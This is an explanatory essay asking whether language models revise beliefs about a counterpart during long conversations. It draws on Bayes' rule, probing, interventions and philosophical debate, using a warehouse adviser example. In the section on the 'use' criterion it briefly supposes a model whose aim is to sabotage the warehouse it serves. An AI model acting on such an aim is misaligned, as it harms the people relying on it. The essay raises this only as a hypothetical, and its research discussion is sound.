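# Whether in-context learning in long conversations counts as belief updating

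## Background: in-context learning, conversation and Bayes' rule

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Suppose one schedules work at a warehouse, and a human adviser tells it every day, in one long chat, whether the morning truck will be late. For the first week, the model accepts the adviser's predictions. Then the truck arrives on time on a day when the adviser had predicted a delay, and the same thing happens a few days later. By the third week, its replies include requests for a second source, and it adds a caveat when it passes on the adviser's warnings.

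Nobody retrained the model in those weeks. Its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output, were the same on the last day as on the first, and only the transcript had grown. Did the model revise a belief about the adviser, or did a longer text simply lead to different output? The same question arises for any *counterpart*, the other party in an interaction, such as a user, an adviser, an opponent in a game or another model. Philosophers dispute what it takes to have a belief, but much of the question can be stated precisely in terms of evidence and probability.

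### How a transformer handles a conversation

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network used in most current language models. Before a chat model processes a conversation, software converts the whole exchange into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special tokens to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that the model then continues this sequence as it would any other text. If the programmer leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

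The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes how information travels between tokens. Each layer computes pairs of keys and values from every vector. Through a process called attention, a later token retrieves some of these pairs. The keys determine which pairs it retrieves, and the values are the information it gets. When the model reaches today's message about a late truck, attention can bring in information from a passage thousands of tokens back, where the same adviser was wrong.

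Each position in a text-writing transformer attends only to itself and earlier positions, so information flows only forwards. When the mistake comes to light, the vectors for the adviser's cheerful first message therefore don't change. Any effect on the model's processing has to appear at later positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

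The model itself retains nothing between turns. *Using the Messages API*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its own text-generation requests in the same way. In effect, the model reads the transcript from the start each time. Servers often cache the keys and values for the earlier text, which saves computation and leaves that text just as available to the model. Because the programmer supplies the history, it can include replies under the model's name that the programmer wrote.

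The *context* is all the text a model can read when it produces its next word, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's newer models. The context may not contain the full record of a conversation. Older Claude models lose their private reasoning from earlier turns, while newer ones keep it by default, so a tally of the adviser's mistakes made in that reasoning may be missing on later turns. Software can also replace the older turns of a very long chat with a summary, a process that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* calls compaction. The model can then see a mistake from the first week only if the summary mentions it.

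*In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its input, with no change to its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term for giving the model an instruction or a set of worked examples (typically 10 to 100) and having it complete the next case without further training. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. The same ambiguity applies to the warehouse example. A model might work out from the record that this person makes mistakes. It might also recognise a familiar sort of dialogue, in which one speaker proves unreliable and the other grows wary, and continue it in the usual way.

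Definitions since then have often stayed close to worked examples. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, define in-context learning as the ability to predict the correct answer to a query from a set of demonstrations. A conversation contains no such neat set. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a much wider definition that covers any sequence of text where the earlier part helps non-trivially in predicting the later part. This includes following instructions, playing a role and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. It also includes discounting an adviser, but their minimal case is just storing an item and reproducing it after a delay. We can therefore infer very little about belief from the label "in-context learning".

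### Bayes' rule and the careful-or-guessing adviser

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for how evidence should change an estimate. In a simple example, an adviser answers yes-or-no questions. The adviser is either careful and right 90% of the time, or guessing and right 50% of the time. Nobody tells the model which. The adviser's type is a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model never sees directly and has to infer.

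The *prior* is the probability given to each hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in. Here the two types start out equally probable. Written as odds, the probability of "careful" divided by the probability of "guessing", that is 0.5/0.5, or 1. Every answer, once the truth is out, then supplies a *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. A right answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of "careful". A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

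posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *posterior* is the probability after the evidence, and it serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. After two right answers and one wrong one, the odds are 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.648, so the probability of "careful" is 0.648/1.648, or 0.39.

| Answers so far | Odds, careful to guessing | Probability of "careful" | Probability that the next answer is right |
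|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Right | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Right, right | 3.24 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.648 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The last column is an average of 0.9 and 0.5, weighted by how probable each type is. (An influential theory of in-context learning, from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, starts from the same kind of average.)

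One wrong answer outweighs two correct answers, but not three, as evidence of whether an adviser is careful or guessing. A guesser is right half the time, so a correct answer does little to distinguish the two types. A wrong answer is stronger evidence because a careful adviser makes a mistake only one time in ten.

The order of the answers does not affect the product, and a summary of the chat that kept only the counts of right and wrong answers would lose nothing useful. Both facts depend on the adviser's type never changing. If advisers can get tired or improve, recent answers should count for more. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, use a task where the hidden quantity, a user's taste in flights, does stay constant, and they reorder the evidence to check whether a model's answers stay the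 same.

The *Bayesian reference* is the posterior that exact use of Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence. It serves as the standard for judging a model's own estimate, but it is only as good as the prior used to compute it. After these three answers, a model that started at even odds would put the probability of "careful" at 0.39, and one that started at nine to one in favour of "careful" would put it at 0.85, though both had followed the rule exactly. A single odd estimate therefore does not show that a model updates badly. How its estimate changes from one answer to the next is better evidence.

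Researchers often measure that change in log-odds, because logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A right answer adds 0.59 and a wrong one subtracts 1.61. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) applies this scale to advice. Its prompts state how reliable a source is, and the benchmark is the shift in log-odds that Bayes' rule gives for that source's suggestion. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options should get no weight, because it is as likely to name any given wrong option as the right one.

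The same reasoning shows how much to discount the warehouse adviser. If their errors are equally common in both directions, the adviser's "late" should multiply the odds of a late truck by about 4 (0.81/0.19) after two right answers, and by about 1.9 (0.66/0.34) after the mistake. *Reliability tracking* means keeping an estimate of how often a counterpart is right, revising it with evidence, and using it to weigh what they say. This is easy in the example because the truth comes out every time, but claims that nobody checks are much harder to learn from.

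### Behaviour, prediction and estimate

When a model starts to hedge, that change in behaviour alone is weak evidence that it holds any view about the adviser. The transcript now contains a mistake and probably an apology, and a text predictor may become cautious after any passage like that, no matter who made the mistake.

It would be stronger evidence if the model also gave a lower probability to the adviser's next answer being right. Even so, the model could predict well without distinguishing careful advisers from guessing ones. The fraction of right answers so far, two out of three, gives 0.67, and the Bayesian calculation gives 0.66. The two methods differ much more when the only evidence is one wrong answer, where the fraction is zero and the Bayesian calculation gives 0.57.

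On the most demanding reading, the model has changed its estimate of the counterpart and uses that estimate in later decisions. Something in the model would then function as a probability of 0.39 that this adviser is careful. It would affect how much the model relies on the next warning, whether it pays for a check, and perhaps whom it consults tomorrow. It would also remain specific to this adviser, without changing the model's estimate of a colleague.

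Decisions depend on costs as well as beliefs, so a model can revise its view of someone and still sensibly act as it did before. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) have models choose three times in a row whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check the work, help or take over, with a stated cost for each action. In a simplified version for the warehouse, suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 100 and a check that always catches the error costs 25. With no track record, the expected loss from unchecked advice is 30, so the model should check. After two right answers the expected loss falls to 19, and the model should rely on the adviser. After the mistake it rises to 34, and the model should check again. If a check costs 40 instead, the model should rely on the adviser throughout, even though its estimate of the adviser changes exactly as before.

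Tsvilodub and colleagues draw similar distinctions in the flight task between the flight a model recommends, the probabilities it assigns to the available flights, and the belief about the user that should underlie both. Several beliefs can produce the same probabilities, and several sets of probabilities can produce the same top choice, so it is unsafe to infer a belief from a choice.

### Reading an estimate from a model, and changing it

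The direct way to measure a model's belief is to ask for it. The estimate the model gives, in words or as probabilities over answer options, is its *stated belief*. A researcher can ask "How likely is it that this adviser is careful?" and note the figure in the reply, or offer the words "careful" and "guessing" and record how probable the model makes each as its next word. Neither approach needs access to the model's internals. However, the question adds new text to the context and may trigger a calculation that the model never made while scheduling trucks. Measuring what a model states is also separate from measuring what it does, and *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both.

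A *decoded belief* is the estimate that a probe produces from a model's internal activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. The probe is usually a *linear probe*, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. To build one for the adviser's type, a researcher would run the language model on many chats in which the type is known, save the activations at a chosen point, and fit the weights that best predict the type. The researcher would then test the probe on new chats. The language model's own weights do not change.

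Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, give two reasons for using such a simple probe. First, a more powerful probe might compute the answer from the raw record, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. Second, the network's own components begin by applying a linear map to these vectors, so a quantity that a linear probe can find is in a form that the rest of the network could use. Sobotka and colleagues stress that their definition of a decoded belief does not require the network to use it. They call the mismatch between the action implied by a model's belief and the action the model takes a *belief-action gap*.

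Researchers test whether a model uses an estimate with an *activation intervention*, in which they change the model's internal activations during a run and see whether its output changes. In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues average the activations from several hundred cases that strongly indicate one preference, then mix that average in equal parts with the activations of another run. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should switch to the flight that the implanted preference favours, and stay the same when the preference makes no difference. They repeat the procedure with a random vector of the same size, since any large enough disturbance might change the output. Qin and colleagues splice together activations recorded from different prompts, choosing splices for which rival hypotheses predict different answers.

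In the warehouse example, the equivalent would be to insert the pattern associated with "careful" at the point in the chat just after the adviser's mistake. If the model then relied on the adviser again, both about trucks and about new subjects, and a random vector of the same size didn't have this effect, the pattern would be part of what determines whose advice the model relies on.

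## Whether reading a transcript can change a belief

One of the clearest denials that a model could revise its view of the warehouse adviser comes from *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that a model trained to be truthful can have beliefs, and that these should be consistent with one another at any given time. But it holds that norms for changing beliefs over time, such as Bayes' rule, do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what a model's evidence would be.

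### What a model's evidence could be

They argue that rational revision is a response to evidence, which people get by perceiving the world or by learning from others in communication. Language models have no perception, and training one on pictures from comic books would not supply it, since those pictures are not properly connected to the world. Without some notion of evidence for the model, they conclude, a rule about responding to evidence cannot be applied to it.

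The weak point is the step about perception, because Hofweber and colleagues also list communication as a source of evidence. A colleague's message that the truck came on time after all is communication in the ordinary sense. Excluding it requires a further premise, perhaps that only something with senses of its own can learn from testimony. Hofweber and colleagues go on to discuss changes of belief through fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and direct editing of the model's weights. Both are poor examples of responding to reasons because they are done to the model from outside, but a conversation involves neither fine-tuning nor weight editing.

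Another objection is that the model has only read the colleague's sentence about a truck, and the sentence may be false. Bayes' rule can account for this by treating the report as weaker evidence than the outcome itself. Suppose that reports of how the adviser did are right 95% of the time. A careful adviser then gets a bad report with probability 0.14 (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), and a guessing one still gets it with probability 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 0.28 instead of 0.2. For a good report it is 1.72 instead of 1.8. After two good reports and a bad one, the probability of "careful" is 0.45, compared with 0.39 if the outcomes were known for certain.

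Hofweber and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with human raters and cameras, but don't treat it as decisive. Raters can reward a model only for what they believe to be true, and a camera can give it only what the camera presents. They note that philosophers have long raised the same problem about human perception, and they allow that a model with a camera could in principle have something like perception. If a camera feed can be evidence, it seems that a gate log of arrival times can be too.

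### Fixed weights and fixed priors

A blunter objection is based on the model's fixed weights rather than on evidence. Because the weights don't change, the model is the same function each day and only its input differs. On this view, the model has no more changed its mind than a calculator that gives 4 for one sum and 6 for the next.

The trouble is that the same description fits an ideal Bayesian agent. Such an agent starts with a single probability function, P₀, which covers every hypothesis and every course the evidence might take. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the standard rule for what happens when it learns E₁ and nothing stronger:

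P₁(H) = P₀(H | E₁)

When E₂ comes in, the agent conditions again, and P₂(H) = P₁(H | E₂), which equals P₀(H | E₁, E₂). However long this goes on, the agent's current opinion is always P₀ conditional on its total evidence, and P₀ itself never changes. In the adviser example, P₀ consists of the even starting odds and the two hit rates. An agent can take in the three answers one day at a time or all at once on the third day, and it arrives at 0.39 either way. (Which of these a model does is a question for experiments that restrict its attention, described later with work on users' preferences.)

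So if an unchanging function ruled out belief revision, Bayesian agents would never revise their beliefs either. The agent changes the probability it gives to "careful", and a model with fixed weights can do the same. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this. They distinguish changes made by training from changes that occur as a model reads a prompt or talks to a user, and say the latter may be temporary belief updates.

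They are reluctant to set rules for such updates, partly because philosophers disagree about the rules for humans. They cite Richard Pettigrew's claim that there are good arguments for *planning* to conditionalise on whatever one learns, but none showing that someone who doesn't follow the plan is irrational. A model's weights look rather like such a plan, which training fixed before the conversation began.

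This reply only removes an obstacle. The calculator is also a fixed function, and nobody thinks it has opinions about sums. P₀ also differs from a language model in that it assigns probabilities to propositions, such as the proposition that this adviser is careful, while a language model assigns them to the next token.

### Learning something or supposing it

A harder objection is that P₀(H | E) is both the probability a Bayesian should give to H after *learning* E and the probability they give to H while merely *supposing* E. Someone who learns E uses this probability for every purpose from then on, while someone who supposes E uses it only within the supposition and otherwise keeps the old one. For example, someone halfway through a detective novel may be 90% sure, given the story so far, that the butler did it, without believing that a real murder took place.

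A language model uses the same mechanism to continue any context, whether it is a stage play about an unreliable adviser or a real log of deliveries. On the sceptical reading, the warehouse model predicts what a wary dispatcher would write next and writes it, without ever coming to distrust anybody.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagination. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, you would be mistaken to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. They argue that the standard for the internal states of a model trained only to predict text is whether they help predict it, so even a detailed picture of the world inside such a model would not consist of beliefs. Training that rewards truthfulness can give those states truth as their standard, and they can then become beliefs.

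Herrmann and Levinstein reject the general form of this argument because what a process selects for does not determine how its products succeed. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some areas because it helps them reproduce. Similarly, a text predictor has good reason to track whether an adviser is reliable, since much of the later text depends on it. That seems right, but text prediction also rewards attention to things unrelated to reliability. In a thriller, an adviser nobody believes anymore tends to be right in the end. If the predictor's estimate of the adviser's reliability rises for that reason, it helps predict the plot but is a poor measure of how reliable the adviser is.

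This suggests some ways to tell the difference. A learned estimate of a counterpart should depend on the counterpart's record, not on the genre. It should carry over to decisions outside the scene where it arose, and it should be much weaker, or absent, when the same events are labelled as fiction.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the last point in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote balanced sets of yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe to tell the factual answers from the false ones. Their score adds up, over the questions, how much higher the probe rates the true answer than the false one. A negative total means that, overall, the probe now rates the false answers as more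 factual than the true ones.

The score turned negative once the model had been told that it was opposite day and had seen a couple of reversed answers. The probe might have picked up which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The score still turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. Using a script written by another model made little difference. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

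The weak effect of the labelled story shows that a model does not process all text alike, and it is what we would hope to see if conversation worked more like learning. The other results are evidence against this. The chakra script shifted the representations even though it contained no evidence that chakras have any power. When the script was an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations swung back and forth, whereas someone weighing both cases should settle down, or at least swing less. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations may follow a role that the conversation cues. If so, a conversation can itself be a supposition, even if nobody says it is one.

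Some roles affect a model less deeply. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report a finding by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) that models can play historical figures convincingly while their representations of what is true stay largely intact. In the adviser's case, we therefore need to check how far the change of estimate extends into the model's representations of what is true, because the label on the transcript doesn't settle this.

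### Four criteria, applied to an adviser

Suppose a researcher finds something in a model's activations that appears to encode how reliable the adviser is. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling such a thing belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They designed the criteria for beliefs in general, and a belief about a counterpart is easier to test in some ways and harder in others.

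To be accurate, the decoded values must be roughly right in cases where the model ought to know. Degrees of belief are tested with a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average only when one reports one's actual probability. The researcher could generate thousands of chats with careful and guessing advisers and score the decoded estimates against the truth. Some models with sensible estimates would score badly on individual chats, because a careful adviser will occasionally make three mistakes in a row. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because it is so hard to say what a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. That difficulty mostly disappears with an invented adviser, because the experimenter wrote all the evidence and the Bayesian reference gives the reasonable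 answer, at least for a stated prior.

A probe can score well without detecting truth if it detects something that correlates with truth in the test data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained probes that identified true statements well, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. In chats with an unreliable adviser, the obvious correlates of unreliability are apologies, corrections and annoyed colleagues. A probe for "guessing" that had learned to detect apologies would score well until it was tested on an adviser who was often wrong but never apologised.

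Coherence means that the model's estimates obey the laws of probability and stay the same when the question is reworded. If the model puts "careful" at 0.39, it should put "guessing" at 0.61 and the chance that the next answer is right at 0.66. Coherence constrains the estimates, but estimates of something other than the model's own view, such as what the adviser's manager thinks of the adviser, could also be coherent.

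Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects. A probe trained on chats about trucks should also work for advice about stock levels or the weather. The estimates themselves need not be the same in each subject, since a person can be excellent on trucks and hopeless on weather. The general evidence is discouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant partly to help the people doing the decoding. A model that represented its estimates in different forms might track the truth in some sense, but it would have no single belief-like representation to monitor.

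Finally, the model has to use the estimate as a belief is used, which researchers test by altering the activations. But beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with aims. If the estimate fell, a model whose aim was to help the warehouse would check more often, whereas one whose aim was to sabotage it might readily pass on the adviser's warnings. Judging whether a model uses the estimate appropriately therefore requires some idea of its aims, and nobody has a full account of those for a whole language model.

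All four criteria apply to a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what to require across time. For an adviser whose type stays fixed, a strict version of the single-moment test makes a separate test of updating unnecessary. The strict version requires the model's estimate at every turn to equal P₀ conditional on the record so far, with the same P₀ throughout, so each estimate follows from the previous one by Bayes' rule. Real models will not meet this requirement exactly.

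### Whether anyone can measure a model's confidence

All this assumes that we can measure a model's degree of belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

If you ask a model how confident it is, the figure it gives depends partly on the random draw that picks each token. Asking a hundred times and looking at the spread helps, but the spread depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Suppose the model is judging an adviser and can answer only "careful" or "guessing", and that at the standard temperature of 1 it gives "careful" a probability of 0.39. At a temperature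 of 0.5 the odds are squared, and the probability falls to 0.29. At a temperature of 2 it rises to 0.44. The adviser's record is the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which tokens the software may pick, is a sensible default, but they see no established mechanism that would make the resulting spread a reliable sign of the model's confidence.

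Reading the probabilities directly avoids the sampling, and Hofweber and colleagues give a formula for it. Ask whether p is the case, add up the probability of every way of agreeing, as(p), and of every way of disagreeing, ds(p), and take

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

as the model's credence, or degree of belief. If a model gives agreement 0.30 and disagreement 0.45 when asked whether the adviser is careful, its credence is 0.40, and the remaining quarter of the probability drops out.

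Keeling and Street consider a principle of this form and reject it. Some of the remaining quarter may be nonsense, but some of it will be replies like "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the question as much as "yes" does. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out because a model ought to say "I am sure" only when its credence is high, and one can't check whether it does so if the phrase helped to define the credence. That is a fair answer to the first problem, but Keeling and Street also object that differently worded versions of the same question get different probabilities, and there is no basis for treating one wording as the right one.

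One way around this is to treat each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden number, rather than as the belief itself, and ask whether one number can account for all the answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They start from interpretationism, a view of belief that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply to language models. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. It requires no further fact about what is going on inside the system.

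Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, how a social science experiment would turn out, and who was lying in the party game Werewolf. In Werewolf, players with hidden roles argue about which of them is the werewolf. The model read the transcript available to an innocent player and judged from it whether a particular other player was guilty. For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses, including stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred the hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others, assuming that a higher *z* always makes a "yes" more likely.

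For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ranked two cases with different outcomes about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using two numbers for *z* instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions depended on how the choice was framed. Many were less likely to act when the same choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

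In the adviser example, a consistent model that simply maximises its expected winnings should accept a bet that wins two points if the adviser is careful and loses one if not, because its estimate of 0.39 is above the break-even probability of one third. After another wrong answer, its estimate should fall to about 0.11, so it should refuse that bet and one that pays four to one, but accept one that pays nine to one. A model that did all this, and also checked the adviser's warnings at the costs its estimate justified, would be behaving as if it had a single estimate that the evidence had changed.

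These results partly answer Keeling and Street, at least for capable models. When they wrote, the case for trusting a model's stated probability was mostly an assumption, and there is now evidence that the stated probability predicts what the model will do. But Keeling and Street take researchers who credit a model with confidence to mean a real state that causes its behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder also studied single decisions, and did not follow a model's estimate of a player from round to round as the accusations came in.

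### What does the updating

Something can revise a belief only if it exists both before and after the revision, and it is not obvious what in a chat system meets that condition. The model, understood as a set of weights, is a poor candidate because the weights don't change during the conversation. The same weights are also used in many other conversations, some of which may include generated text defending an adviser much like this one. The hardware is a poor candidate too, because successive messages from one chat may go to servers in different states, and each server handles many chats at once.

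Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin think we talk to a "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. The two proposals differ only when a service switches models partway through a chat, in which case Chalmers holds that the user is still talking to the same entity, while Beckmann and Butlin hold that a new one has replaced it.

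Jonathan Birch (2025) thinks both describe an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument at length. He argues that every step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that ten exchanges might run in ten data centres, connected only by the written record. If he is right, nothing in the warehouse ever changed its mind about the adviser, because each step was a new, short-lived process that read the record, formed a view and stopped.

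Beckmann and Butlin reply that more survives than the words. In work they cite, Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". Researchers found that a feature for the word "rabbit" was active before the line began and steered the line towards that ending. The transcript doesn't show this plan. When a chat moves to a new server, the server usually recomputes the keys and values from the text. Because the weights are the same, this recovers practically the same internal states, including the plan. A different model given the same words would probably have produced a different ending.

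Birch's point poses only a limited problem for reliability tracking. Suppose that one server computes an estimate of 0.39 on Monday and another computes it again on Tuesday from the same record. Whether that is one lasting belief or two matching ones may matter a great deal for identity or welfare, but it makes no difference to how well the system weighs the adviser's next warning. Herrmann and Levinstein cite several philosophers who take a similar view of people, denying that rationality puts any real constraint on how a person's beliefs relate across time. Switching models can make a difference, however, because a new model with a more favourable prior would rate the adviser more highly on the same record. To an observer, that would look like restored trust, although the adviser had done nothing to earn it.

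The text that a model writes while reasoning also matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then sampled several probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A model with the same weights could therefore reach different beliefs about the same case, if its estimates count as beliefs. Predictions usually kept some of their accuracy across different lines of reasoning, so the weights clearly contribute as well.

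The believer could also be the character the model plays. Keeling and Street argue that a character arises between user and model during a conversation, and that it has mental states if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict what happens. When two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, their queen and their bard seem to have beliefs, but we can explain the game more simply by referring only to the two players. Keeling and Street argue that a chat has no such simpler explanation. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes the rival view that our exchanges with chatbots are a kind of make-believe. On that view, we say "the assistant has stopped trusting the adviser" as part of the make-believe.

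Characters matter here because they can shift without any new information about the adviser. In a small experiment with the open model Qwen 3, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They edited the stored keys and values for its past replies, moving them towards the ordinary assistant character, without changing the transcript. Asked who it was ten times in each condition, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" before the edit and a language model after it. If a model's estimate of an adviser depends on the model's character in the same way, a shift in character could change the estimate. One could describe that as a new believer replacing the old one, or as one believer changing its mind for no good reason, but in either case the change would not be a response to evidence.

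### Working standards, from weakest to strongest

The minimum standard for belief updating is that the model's replies vary with the transcript roughly as a Bayesian's would. A model can meet this standard even if its weights are fixed and a new server handles each message. But a model that is merely continuing a play about a bad adviser can meet it too, so meeting it shows that the model conditions on the transcript, not whether it has learned anything.

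An interpretationist requires more varied evidence. A single estimate has to predict what the model says about the adviser, which bets it takes and when it pays for a check, and it has to keep doing so as the record grows. A model fails if its words imply one level of trust and its choices imply another, and no consistent set of aims reconciles them. Neither passing nor failing this test establishes anything about what is inside the model.

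Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria require an internal state that is reasonably accurate about advisers, is coherent, can be read the same way across subjects, and affects what the model does. A model could meet the interpretationist's standard but fail these criteria if its consistent behaviour came from many separate mechanisms that didn't draw on a common estimate.

The strictest standard adds Hofweber and colleagues' condition on belief, that the state must track the truth about the adviser and not just what would make a plausible next line. The estimate should then not depend on the genre or the model's current character, and it should change when the facts do. If a colleague explains that the adviser's one mistake was staged for a training exercise, the estimate should go back from 0.39 to 0.76, and the model should accept the next warning without paying for a check.

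## How in-context learning can carry out Bayesian inference

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. This alone could lead the model to estimate hidden quantities such as a speaker's reliability, even though nobody sets out to teach it to judge advisers.

### Why text prediction rewards inference

Suppose that every training document has a latent variable θ, with prior p(θ), that affects the whole text. In a collection of warehouse logs, θ might be the adviser's type. The model reads a context c and gives each possible next token y a probability q(y | c). Its penalty is −log q(y | c) for the token that actually follows, so confident mistakes cost the most. For a given context the expected penalty is

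−Σ_y p(y | c) log q(y | c)

where p is the true probability. This is lowest when q equals p. After two right answers and a wrong one, for instance, the adviser's next answer has a 66% chance of being right. A model that gives this outcome a probability of 0.66 has an expected penalty of 0.64 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a model that says 0.5 and 0.85 for one that says 0.9.

The laws of probability let us rewrite the target as a sum over the hidden variable:

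p(y | c) = Σ_θ p(y, θ | c) = Σ_θ p(y | c, θ) p(θ | c)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the text so far. The best predictor therefore averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. The adviser's 0.66 is one such average.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove a version of this for models that learn from example pairs. They point out that the theorem defines the best function but doesn't show that any particular network can learn it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that deployed models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

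### Xie's mixture of hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues apply this argument to in-context learning. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates each document by moving between hidden states and emitting tokens as it goes. Each document has a concept θ that fixes the probability of each move. Their informal example is a short biography, which typically goes from name to nationality to occupation. To continue a biography sensibly, a language model has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is.

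The same skill could explain how GPT-3 completes a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". The examples share a concept, and a model that infers it will answer "Polish". But such prompts differ from the ordinary documents the model learned from. Biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each transition between examples is improbable and could mislead the model about the concept.

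Xie and colleagues prove that inference can survive this mismatch. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt. After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of any other concept θ, relative to θ*, by

exp(n × r_n(θ))

where r_n(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If this average settles at a negative number for every rival concept, the rivals' weights shrink to zero and only θ* remains. The proof requires the evidence within each example to outweigh the largest error that its join could introduce. Suppose an example favours θ* over a rival by 1.0 on the log scale, and the join costs at most 0.4. The rival then loses at least 0.6 per example, and after ten examples its relative weight has fallen to 0.0025 or less. If the join could cost 1.2, the proof would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary transitions per join.

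To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) from five concepts and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training documents all had the same concept, when their transitions were random, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

Other results fit the theory less well. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out documents equally well, but the 16-layer model was right on 85% of prompts, compared with 81% for the 12-layer model. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although someone who knew the examples were independent would ignore their order.

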